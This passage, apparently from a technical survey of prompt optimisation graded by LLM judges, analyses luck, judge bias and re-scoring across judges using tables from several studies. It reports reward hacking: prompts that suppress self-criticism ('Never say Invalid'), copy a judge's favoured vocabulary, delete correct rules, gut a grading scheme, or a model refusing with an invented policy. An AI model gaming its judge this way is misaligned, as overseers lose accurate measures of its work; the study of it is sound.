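On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 would gain on average by luck alone. MultiNLI was the only dataset where the best gain was clearly larger than chance would explain. The gains expected from chance are high here because the worst group's score is based on only a fraction of the examples, and which group is worst can change. They were about a third as large for accuracy on the whole test set, so 0.027 can't serve as a standard allowance for chance in other studies.

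The same calculation works on stored scores from a judge. It allows for luck in the choice of test cases but counts anything the judge consistently overrates as real quality.

### A research agent tested on new topics

The worked example's seven prompts, 24 tasks and standard deviation of 0.29 match a prompt search that Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. GEPA rewrote two prompts, one for planning the work and writing the report and one for searching. GPT-5.4 was the task model, GPT-5.5 the optimiser model, and smaller OpenAI models the judges.

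The score is a correctness check multiplied by a weighted sum of four citation measures:

R = correct × (w₁ × link + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × support + w₄ × numbering).

The measures are whether the cited page exists in the collection, is about the claim and supports it, and whether the citations are properly numbered. A wrong answer scores zero however good its citations are.

Questions about the same article can share answers, so Lumer and colleagues kept all the questions on a topic together. They used 24 training tasks from 12 topics, 24 validation tasks from another 12, and 500 held-out tasks from 254 more. They ran the search three times with different random seeds:

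| Search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Every held-out gain was clearly above zero. In the first search, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.051 to 0.107, and the new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. But reporting only the validation gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

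Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to selection from a small validation set with a noisy judge, and their figures fit that explanation. The first search's winner scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the held-out set, while the starting prompt scored 0.030 lower. The correctness check made the validation score especially sensitive to a few tasks. When they re-scored the validation set, the starting prompt passed the check on 21 of the 24 tasks and the winner passed on all of them. Those three tasks could account for about half of the 0.202.

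Simple luck may not explain the whole difference. The held-out results imply a correlation of about 0.38 between the two prompts' scores on the same task, which lowers the expected overstatement in the worked example from 0.08 to about 0.06, but the average difference over the three searches was 0.11. Three searches are too few to tell whether that excess is real, but Hu and Tang also found that GEPA's overstatement, where it was large, was 1.1 to 1.9 times their prediction. They point out that GEPA uses the validation scores both to choose which candidates to develop and to pick the winner.

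### Memorised answers that earned nothing

The first search's winning prompts contained lists of training questions with their answers and sources, which made up 52% of the words in the planning prompt and 39% in the searching prompt. The copied answers could hardly have inflated the validation score, because the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks.

Lumer and colleagues checked whether the lists helped on the training questions. The new prompts scored 0.090 higher on those 24 questions, about the same gain as on new topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics with memorised answers and 0.154 for the others. Some of the memorised answers did not match the dataset's answers.

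This is reasonable evidence that the lists didn't raise the score, but 24 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The agent also had little room to improve, since it already answered 92% of these questions correctly without the lists. Copied answers could raise the score a lot on a task where the model doesn't know the answers and can't look them up.

Removing the lists left the prompts' general rules, such as putting the answer first and giving each claim its own citation. On 100 held-out tasks, the prompts without the lists scored 0.047 higher than the starting prompts, and the full prompts scored 0.083 higher. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the 0.036 difference between the two versions was clearly different from zero, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

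### Four ways of setting up the judge

Lumer and colleagues also varied the search judge. The reference set-up scored each answer once on a fine scale and gave the optimiser model separate comments on each citation measure. The other three set-ups each changed one part of this. One used a coarse three-level scale, one scored each answer three times, and one replaced the separate comments with a single number. Each set-up had two searches with different seeds. The reference judge then scored all the resulting prompts on 120 held-out tasks.

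| Search judge | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Coarse scale | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Three scorings | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| One number, no separate comments | +0.040 | −0.021 |

Reducing the feedback to one number turned a held-out gain into a loss. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser model no longer receiving information about what was wrong. A comment that a page doesn't support a claim points to a rule about checking sources, while a score of 0.6 could have many causes. The explanation is plausible, but one of the two searches without comments appears to have found no acceptable prompt, so the negative average comes largely from the other.

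Scoring each answer three times did not improve the held-out gain. Repetition averages out variation in the judge's scores for the same answer, but it does not remove the chance effects of using only 24 validation tasks or any error that the judge makes every time.

### Length, layout and wording

Even when luck plays no part, the search favours prompts whose outputs match the judge's consistent preferences, without having to identify those preferences. If longer answers score higher, the search will keep prompts that happen to produce longer answers.

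Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured such preferences by showing five judges pairs of answers with the same content. In one set, one answer had markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

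| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for formatted text could be justified, because readers may also find it easier to use. But on 30 of the pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on average. A search guided by one of those four judges could raise its score by changing only the layout. The judges also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers, so a search might lengthen answers under one judge and shorten them under another. All five judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different preferences.

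Most of the evidence on what happens under optimisation comes from training a model's parameters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys the ways models earn higher scores without doing the task better, and names writing style, particularly length, as the most common. Grading against a checklist doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of checklist-graded training in which 90.2% of the marks were for things the answer had to include. Longer answers met more of these requirements, but length made no difference to whether answers left out what they were supposed to.

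Penalising length can remove useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting one bias may redirect the optimisation towards another. Not every search produces longer answers, and Lumer and colleagues' reports stayed at about 3,200 tokens (words or parts of words).

When the optimiser model receives the judge's comments, the judge's preferences can enter the prompt directly. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* used ProTeGi on Swiss law exam questions with two judges. Criticisms from DeepSeek-V3, the stricter judge, were mostly about what the answers included. The prompts written from its comments were full of prohibitions and rules about particular cases, and some contained invented legal terms. Criticisms from Qwen3-32B were mostly about omissions, and they led to prompts with general outlines for an answer. The contrast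 comes from reading the prompts after one search per combination of judge and task model, so some of it may be chance.

### A pass rate that rose from 23.1% to 80.0%

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the production case in which a new prompt copied the judge's vocabulary. The system decided whether each contract clause violated a policy, quoted the relevant text and explained its decision. A judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's.

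The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation used them. More explanations passed, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. Nobody had given the optimiser information about the judge's preference, but changing the wording was an easier way to raise the score than finding defects more accurately.

Wahi's paper is a field report based on single runs on suites of 9 to 100 cases, and it doesn't give the precision figures. The compliance suites, which graded explanations, had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates cover different numbers of cases. The report shows that a search can find a judge's preference for certain words, but not how often this happens or how large the effect usually is.

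Searches in the same project also favoured prompts that fitted errors in other parts of the grading. A data-processing fault had labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The system correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake because it contradicted the label, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In another case, the optimiser was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. It replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it gave every item a default rating of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because these default ratings were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been.

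Reading the winning prompt can catch cases like these, and Biddulph and Carroll found that optimised prompts often described the exploit in plain language. The judge's preference for a certain tone or layout is harder to spot, because an instruction to write that way looks like ordinary advice.

### Why a held-out set removes the luck but not the bias

Hu and Tang's formula extends to a judge that overrates some prompts more than others. Let t be the standard deviation of the judge's bias across the candidates, and suppose that bias, true quality and luck are unrelated. With V = s² + t² + e², the winner differs from the average candidate in three ways:

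- its true quality is higher by κs²/√V;
- the judge overrates it by an extra κt²/√V;
- luck adds κe²/√V.

New tasks bring new luck, so the last part averages out to zero on a held-out set. The judge's bias remains if the same judge grades the answers. The table gives the winner's expected lead over the average candidate for seven candidates, with s and t both 0.03 and the same variation between tasks as before:

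| Winner's lead | 24 validation tasks | 2,400 validation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On the validation tasks | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| On new tasks, same judge | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| In true quality | 0.017 | 0.028 |

With 24 validation tasks, about two-thirds of the apparent lead is luck, which testing on the held-out set reveals. With 2,400, the validation and held-out results agree almost perfectly, but half of the lead is still due to the judge's bias. A larger validation set makes the search better at finding both good prompts and overrated ones. A real optimiser may do worse, because it writes new candidates in response to the judge's scores and comments, which can make the judge's bias vary more between candidates.

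Similar gains on search and held-out cases can therefore be falsely reassuring. On Wahi's largest suite, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. This is evidence that the prompt was not fitted to particular cases, and Wahi also offers it as evidence that the improvement generalises. But a language model graded both sets, so a change that raised the judge's scores without improving the outputs would have produced the same pattern.

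Lumer and colleagues' held-out gain is partly protected from the judge's mistakes, because part of the score didn't need a judge. A program can check whether a cited page exists in the collection, and the score for that rose from 0.827 to 0.913 on 200 held-out tasks. The scores for relevance and factual support rose by similar amounts, but they came from judges of the same model family as the task and optimiser models. A small re-scoring with another developer's judge also showed a gain.

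*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how large the bias can become on test questions. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B to write answers that the same model would pass when judging without a reference answer. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The judge passed 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the correct result, the judge's scores were not inflated in this way.

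This experiment changed the model's parameters, which usually allows larger changes in behaviour than a new prompt does. Zhou also had the model answer with little reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. A pass/fail judge can overstate a score by at most the share of wrong answers, so it can overstate a weak task model's score by more. When the model reasoned step by step, it was right on 84% of questions before training, and after training the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points.

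The judge passed 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution while looking at the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading. Using this second procedure during training prevented the inflation. The procedure depends on questions with a definite answer and a judge that can solve them, as this one could about 93% of the time.

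Grading the held-out set with a different judge removes only the effect of biases that the two judges don't share. In Zhou's experiment, a Llama judge that wasn't used in training passed 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after. For a Gemma judge, the rate rose from 76% to 92%.

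## Searching with a cheap judge and reporting with a stronger one

A prompt search needs far more grading than the final report on it. Biddulph and Carroll let each GEPA search grade up to 1,000 answers. One of their test sets had 100 examples, so comparing the starting and optimised prompts on it takes about 200 more grades. Suppose a strong judge costs ten times as much per answer as a cheap one. Using the strong judge for both a full search and the report costs as much as 12,000 cheap grades, while searching with the cheap judge and reporting with the strong one costs as much as 3,000.

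The money saved by using a cheap judge can pay for more searches. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* followed only one line of revisions in each search, partly because judging long legal answers was expensive, and used the same random seed every time. Biddulph and Carroll ran each set-up three times, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on chance. But a cheap judge may be easier to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found in training experiments that, within a model family, models learned to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones.

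### Choosing the reporting judge

The simplest arrangement is to use one judge for both jobs. The search and the report then share a scale, so a difference between validation and held-out gains can't come from a change of judge. But the judge's consistent errors affect both. Wu and colleagues raise this problem about their own results on MS MARCO, a set of questions from search-engine users, where Llama 3.3 did both jobs. In a random sample of ten prompts from each method, Llama gave PDO's prompts an average of 4.68 and SPO's 4.50. Every judge from another model family that re-scored the same outputs also put PDO ahead, so PDO's lead was probably not just a product of Llama's biases.

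A second judge helps only if it avoids the first one's mistakes. Suppose the search judge is wrong on a share q of answers, the reporting judge is wrong on a share r, and their errors have a correlation of φ. The reporting judge then repeats this share of the search judge's mistakes:

r + φ √{ r(1 − r)(1 − q) / q }.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, measured the correlations among 21 judge configurations. The average was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different ones. If the search judge is wrong on 20% of answers, those correlations give:

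| Reporting judge | Same family as the search judge | Another family |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than the search judge (20% wrong) | repeats 62% of its mistakes | repeats 47% |
| Stronger than the search judge (10% wrong) | repeats 42% | repeats 30% |

On these figures, a stronger judge from the same family is slightly better than an unrelated judge that is no stronger. The best choice is a stronger judge from another family, but even it repeats nearly a third of the cheap judge's mistakes. The correlations come from one labelling project and may differ on other tasks. A search also doesn't pick the cheap judge's mistakes at random, so the share repeated on optimised outputs could be higher or lower.

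Adding more judges to the report helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that carry the same information is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

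Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges already provide about 2.0, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

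The best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on all three sets of questions, scoring 84.2% to the panel's 77.7% on one of them. But in *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than every individual judge. A panel is most useful when nobody knows which judge is best, and a judge's reputation is a poor guide to that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on one of Kohli's sets, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, came first on another.

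Researchers who use a panel also have to count its votes properly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) took samples of 100 pairs of answers, each pair judged by the same ten models. Counting every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

### The word-chain task

Biddulph and Carroll's study shows why researchers might keep the cheap judge for part of the report even when they have a stronger one. In one of their tasks, the model has to connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, gives the example ROCK → ROLL → DICE, from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model must then list as many reasons as possible why each phrase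 in its chain might be invalid.

The search judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the whole answer. If it rejects any link, the answer scores 0. Otherwise a two-word chain scores 1.0, and each extra word lowers the score by 0.1. Because GPT-5-mini also reads any self-criticism in the answer, a model that admits a link is weak may lead the judge to reject it. The highest-scoring optimised prompt tells the model to call every link valid and includes the instruction "Never say "Invalid" or express doubt about your own answer."

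Biddulph and Carroll call the score that guides the search the proxy reward. They report it beside a "true reward", which is the average of two other scores:

| Score | Judge | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | GPT-5-mini | The whole answer |
| Chain quality (half of the true reward) | GPT-5-mini | Only the chain and its phrases |
| Self-criticism (half of the true reward) | GPT-5 | The whole answer |

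The chain-quality score uses the same judge and grading instructions as the proxy reward and differs only in leaving out the commentary. The best prompt had a proxy reward of 0.63 and a true reward of 0.24. Since 92% of its answers contained no genuine self-criticism, its self-criticism score was 0.08, and its chain-quality score must have been about 2 × 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.40. Removing the commentary therefore lowered the score of the same chains by about 0.23, more than a third.

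If GPT-5 had graded the stripped answers, nobody could tell how much of that drop came from the commentary and how much from GPT-5 being stricter or more lenient. Biddulph and Carroll could use the stronger judge for the self-criticism score because the search had no matching score to compare it with. Some of the 0.23 may have been deserved, since the commentary often included an example of the phrase in use, which may have helped the judge to recognise a real one.

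One half of the true reward can also improve without the other. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the exploitative instructions from the optimised prompts. The average true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49, and the share of answers without genuine self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%. By the same arithmetic, chain quality was about 0.25 before the deletion and 0.23 after it, so the gain came from the self-criticism and not from better chains.

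GPT-5-mini also apparently accepts many ordinary word pairs that the task rules out, which is a drawback of keeping it. The task requires phrases whose meaning can't be fully worked out from their individual words, and the grading instructions give "PARK by the SEA" as an example of an invalid link. Yet the best prompt recommends linking words through "the", with phrases such as "eat the" and "the house", and another optimised prompt describes ordinary pairs such as "the car" as "acceptable and high-scoring". GPT-5-mini would accept these pairs with or without commentary, so the 0.40 may itself be too high.

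Having both judges grade the full and stripped versions of each answer would separate the two problems. The difference between one judge's scores for the two versions would measure the effect of the commentary, and the difference between the two judges' scores for the stripped version would show whether GPT-5 grades the phrases more strictly.

### Human labels and a second judge

Biddulph and Carroll compared several of their judges with two human annotators, who each labelled the same 120 items using the judges' marking instructions, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed with the annotators on 88% of labels (Cohen's kappa 0.76), and the annotators agreed with each other on 93% (kappa 0.85).

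Three-quarters of the items tested whether a judge could spot an exploit described in a prompt or in a model's reasoning. On the other quarter, the judges assessed actual answers, and agreement was 80% with a kappa of 0.60. The check on the self-criticism judge used only 15 answers, and the judge agreed with each annotator on 13 of them.

The annotators did not check the judge that decided whether word chains were valid. Biddulph and Carroll mainly wanted to know whether optimised prompts describe their exploits openly, so it made sense to check the judges that measured this. But to tell whether the chains improved, readers need to know how well GPT-5-mini recognises a set phrase, which the 88% does not measure.

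The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 repeat the search for exploits in 500 optimised prompts. It disagreed with GPT-5 on 4.2% of them overall, but on 15 of the 63 word-chain prompts (24%). In 14 of those 15, Opus found an exploit where GPT-5 had found none. One of the researchers reviewed eight disagreements, including some about models' reasoning, and agreed with Opus on five. Opus used high reasoning effort and GPT-5 minimal effort, so effort may explain the difference as much as the model does. The study's main conclusion, that optimised prompts reveal frequent exploits more reliably than the reasoning of trained models does, would hold even if Opus were right every time.

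### Whether family ties affected the results

Biddulph and Carroll publish the highest-scoring prompt for each of eight versions of their tasks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote five of them, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three and GPT-5.2 wrote none. If GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 favoured prompts written by GPT-5.2, which is from the same model family, the effect was too small to put it first in any of the eight.

Six of those eight are weak evidence about favouritism because they come from multiple-choice questions that a program scored. GPT-5-mini graded only two tasks: the word chains, where Claude wrote the best prompt, and a task about users with delusional beliefs, where Gemini wrote the best prompt. Each of these winners was the best of 36 searches, so GPT-5-mini could still have given GPT-5.2's prompts a small boost on average without any of them finishing first.

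Biddulph and Carroll tested whether a change in the search method raised the score by comparing each run only with others that used the same optimiser model, so any such favouritism would mostly cancel out. The task model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came from a different developer than the judges, which makes favouritism towards the answers themselves less likely.

### Blind spots that survive a change of judge

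Tricks that a model learns from a weaker judge can also raise its scores from a stronger one, but changing the judge can expose them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models to score well with small judges and then graded the results with a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, their scores kept rising while the larger judge's began to fall.

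When the small judges reasoned before judging, gpt-oss-120b also gave the answers high scores. Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy and then declare the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, these answers also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative writing test. The small judges were especially likely to share gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses because they had learned from its verdicts, but GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. These experiments involved training models rather than searching for prompts, so they don't show how often a prompt search would find such a trick.

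The marking scheme can also have blind spots, which remain when a new judge applies the same scheme. In the task about delusional beliefs, the proxy reward favours agreement with users who trust AI. For sceptical users it uses five criteria, one of which is whether the answer suggests talking to a human. The true reward applies those five criteria to everyone. Optimised prompts often told the model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals. This advice raises the true reward whichever model applies the criteria, but Biddulph and Carroll say that always giving it would be undesirable.

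### Strictness and the starting prompt

A smaller gain under the reporting judge doesn't prove that the search exploited the cheap one. Suppose the task model is right on 50% of cases with the starting prompt and 60% with the optimised one. Each judge below has the same error rates for both prompts, so neither is favouring the new one:

| Judge | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
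| Lenient search judge (passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones) | 67.5% | 73.0% | 5.5 points |
| Strict reporting judge (passes 40% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones) | 21.0% | 24.8% | 3.8 points |

The gain falls by almost a third only because the strict judge rejects so many right answers. A different strict judge, which passes 70% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, would give a gain of 6.5 points, more than the lenient judge gives. Strictness alone therefore doesn't determine whether the gain shrinks or grows.

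The reporting judge must also score the starting prompt's answers. Subtracting the search judge's 67.5% from the reporting judge's 24.8% would make a real improvement look like a loss of 42.7 points. If the reporting judge were more lenient, the same mistake would make a prompt that hadn't improved look better.

Re-scoring the starting prompt with the stronger judge also shows whether the weaker judge had already scored it too high. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own chains under any prompt, so the search could not have raised the score much by suppressing criticism. The weaker judge's scores for the starting and optimised prompts would both have been too high, but the difference between them could still have been about right.

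Grading the other prompts from the search with both judges can help to show whether the reporting judge is stricter or the winning prompt exploits weaknesses in the search judge. If the gaps between most prompts shrink by about the same proportion under the reporting judge, that judge is probably just stricter, or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the winner loses much more of its lead than the others do, the search judge was probably overrating it. Some of the winner's lead in the search was luck, so both judges should grade answers to held-out questions for this comparison.

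### Several judges during the search

Some optimisers, such as Gradient-guided Multi-judge Prompt Optimization (ACL 2026), use several judges during the search. This reduces how much a prompt's score rises from matching one judge's odd preference, unless the other judges share that preference.

The earlier example of a search over seven candidates gives a sense of how much this helps. There, true quality and the judge's bias both had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the candidates. If three judges' biases correlate at 0.34, like the errors of unrelated judges in *SynthAVE*, averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the bias by (1 + 2 × 0.34) / 3 = 0.56. The table shows how much better the winning prompt truly is than the average candidate. The last two rows need the same number of grades:

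| Search | Starting from 24 validation tasks | Starting from 2,400 validation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| Three judges | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| One judge, three times as many tasks | 0.022 | 0.029 |

With 24 tasks, luck causes most of the errors in choosing a prompt, and extra judges barely help. Tripling the number of tasks is a better use of the grading budget, though it also means running the task model more often. Extra judges help more with 2,400 tasks, where luck hardly matters, but few searches have validation sets that large. Most searches should therefore add tasks before adding judges.

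Instead of averaging the judges' scores, a search could use the lowest score that any judge gives, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. This blocks tricks that work on only some of the judges, but it gives the strictest judge the most influence. If that judge often rejects good answers, the search will throw away real improvements.

Using every good judge in the search also leaves none to score the final prompts independently. A team with access to three strong model families could use judges from two during the search and keep the third for the final scores.

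## Whether the winner changes when another judge scores the same outputs

A team that has held back a judge for the final scores can also use it to check the original result. If the team saved the task model's outputs for each prompt, both judges can grade the same text, so a difference between their results can't come from the task model answering differently the second time. Re-scoring takes little compute compared with a new search, and it shows whether a published lead depends on the choice of judge.

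### How to re-score a comparison

1. Run the task model on held-out questions under every prompt in the comparison, including the starting prompt. Store each output with the question, the model version and the settings.
2. Give every judge the same outputs, grading instructions, reference answers and scale, without the names of the methods. Record each judge's version and reasoning setting.
3. Have the original judge grade everything a second time.
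4. Keep only the questions for which every judge returned a usable grade for every method.
5. For each judge, calculate the gain of each method over the starting prompt and the gaps between the methods, question by question.
6. Compare the gaps and the order of the methods across judges.

Without the third step, nobody can tell the effect of changing the judge from ordinary variation in one judge's grades. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) therefore reports how far each effect of changing the judge exceeds the disagreement between two runs of the same judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had language models score research proposals, then replaced each model with its next version. This changed 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 12 to 35 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

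The fourth step matters because some judges refuse to grade some outputs. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 grading requests and GPT-6 Luna refused none. If one method's outputs trigger more refusals, averages over the outputs each judge graded will cover different questions.

To measure how much the gap between methods A and B changes from judge 1 to judge 2, take this difference for each question i:

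D(i) = [s₁(A, i) − s₁(B, i)] − [s₂(A, i) − s₂(B, i)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two judges' scores. The average of D is the change in the gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n. It is a common mistake to skip this and note only that the gap is statistically significant under one judge but not under the other. That can happen when the two judges hardly differ.

D is the gap between the methods as scored by one judge, minus the gap as scored by the other. The true gap is the same for both judges, so it cancels, and D measures only the difference between their errors. If D averages 3 points, at least one judge has an average error of 1.5 points or more, but D doesn't show which. If D averages zero, both judges may be right on average, or both may have the same average error.

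Re-scoring also keeps the prompts fixed, so it can't show which prompts a search would have found using a different judge. That requires new searches.

### PDO and SPO under five judges

Wu and colleagues randomly selected ten prompts produced by their Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) and ten produced by SPO, then re-scored the stored answers from those prompts. The answers were to the Description questions in MS MARCO, and each judge scored them from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

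| Judge | PDO | SPO | PDO's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (also the search judge) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO won with every judge, but its largest margin was more than twice its smallest. The margin with Llama was close to 0.15, the average for the other four.

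Differences in the judges' strictness don't explain why their margins vary. Llama, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave SPO almost identical average scores, but their margins were 0.18, 0.12 and 0.09. Model family doesn't explain it either, since one Claude judge gave the largest margin and the other gave the smallest.

It is harder to say whether the smaller margins are distinguishable from zero, because Wu and colleagues attach a ± of 0.06 to 0.08 to each average without defining it. If it is the standard deviation among the ten prompts, even Claude Sonnet 4.5's margin is about 3.4 standard errors. If it is the standard error of each average, that margin is only 1.1 standard errors, and GPT-4o's is the only one above 1.96. The agreement of all five judges doesn't settle this, because they graded the same outputs and any luck in the choice of prompts or questions would have affected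 all their scores.

Llama judged the searches that produced all 20 prompts. PDO had used 500 of Llama's verdicts by its tenth round, while a full SPO run used 60, so PDO had more chances to fit Llama's preferences. If the other judges share some of those preferences, PDO benefits under all five judges. The reference answers limit this benefit, because a judge that compares an answer with a reference has less room to reward style. Wu and colleagues tried another search judge only on reasoning tasks, so it is unknown whether PDO would also beat SPO on MS MARCO if, for example, Claude judged both searches.

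They also checked Llama's scores against people's preferences on 20 questions, five from each of four MS MARCO tasks. They picked questions on which Llama had given the PDO and SPO answers different scores. Ten graduate students compared each pair without knowing which method had produced which answer. On average, 87% of the students preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher.

This is reassuring about which answer Llama picks when it doesn't score a tie. The check leaves out the cases Llama scored as ties, which people might not have considered equal. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the students chose PDO's answer, so the check is stronger evidence for Llama as a judge than for PDO as a method. The 200 choices cover only 20 questions, too few for a precise estimate.

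### Two search judges on Swiss law exams

The Prompt Duel Optimizer comparison used one search judge for both methods. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, by Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, varied both the search judge and the reporting judge. The study used LEXam, a benchmark of open questions from Swiss university law exams. ProTeGi ran for six rounds, using 60 questions to generate criticisms and 240 to choose prompts. The held-out set had 2,541 questions. Each of the four task models also acted as its own optimiser model.

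One set of searches used Qwen3-32B as the search judge and the other used DeepSeek-V3. Elganayni and colleagues call Qwen lenient and DeepSeek strict because Qwen usually gives the same answers higher marks. Both judges scored the results from both sets, so the two sets can be treated as competing methods. The scores below are out of 100, with standard errors between 0.35 and 0.58.

| Task model | Reporting judge | Starting prompt | Lenient search | Strict search | Lead of the lenient search |
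|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen | 51.91 | 57.36 | 54.22 | +3.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek | 46.27 | 53.44 | 49.67 | +3.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen | 60.99 | 65.19 | 61.99 | +3.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek | 55.78 | 59.28 | 58.57 | +0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen | 64.17 | 70.68 | 67.38 | +3.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek | 62.92 | 66.84 | 67.64 | −0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | Qwen | 63.00 | 69.74 | 68.77 | +0.97 |
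| Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek | 56.61 | 68.67 | 62.58 | +6.09 |

Every optimised prompt beat the starting prompt under both judges, by between 1.0 and 12.1 points, so the claim that optimisation raised the scores holds under either judge. It is less certain which of the two searches is better. The lenient search won under both judges for three task models, but for gpt-oss-120b it won under Qwen and lost under DeepSeek.

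DeepSeek's 0.80-point preference for the strict search is about 1.3 standard errors, so it is compatible with a tie or a small lead for either search. The 4.10-point fall in the lead between the two judges is much clearer, at almost five standard errors even if the analysis ignores that both judges graded answers to the same questions. The judges do disagree about the relative quality of these two prompts, but it is uncertain which prompt DeepSeek would prefer on a larger set of questions.

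The table shows no consistent sign that the searches fitted their prompts to their own judges. If each search had mainly exploited its own judge's quirks, the lenient search would do relatively better under Qwen and the strict search relatively better under DeepSeek. That happened for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, by 2.5 and 4.1 points, but the opposite happened for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-235B, by 0.6 and 5.1 points. The average advantage under a search's own judge is 0.2 points.

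The lenient search leads by an average of 2.7 points under Qwen and 2.4 under DeepSeek. But each cell comes from a single search, and the standard errors account only for the choice of exam questions. Treating the four task models as a sample of four searches gives a 95% confidence interval for the average lead of about 0.9 to 4.4 points under Qwen and −2.5 to 7.4 under DeepSeek. Most of the average lead under DeepSeek comes from one task model, Qwen3-235B.

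Changing the judge can also change which task model scores higher. With the starting prompts, both judges scored gpt-oss-120b above Qwen3-235B. With the prompts from the lenient search, the Qwen judge still scored gpt-oss-120b higher, by 0.9 points, even though Qwen3-235B is from its own family. The DeepSeek judge scored Qwen3-235B higher by 1.8 points.

### How the legal study measures transfer

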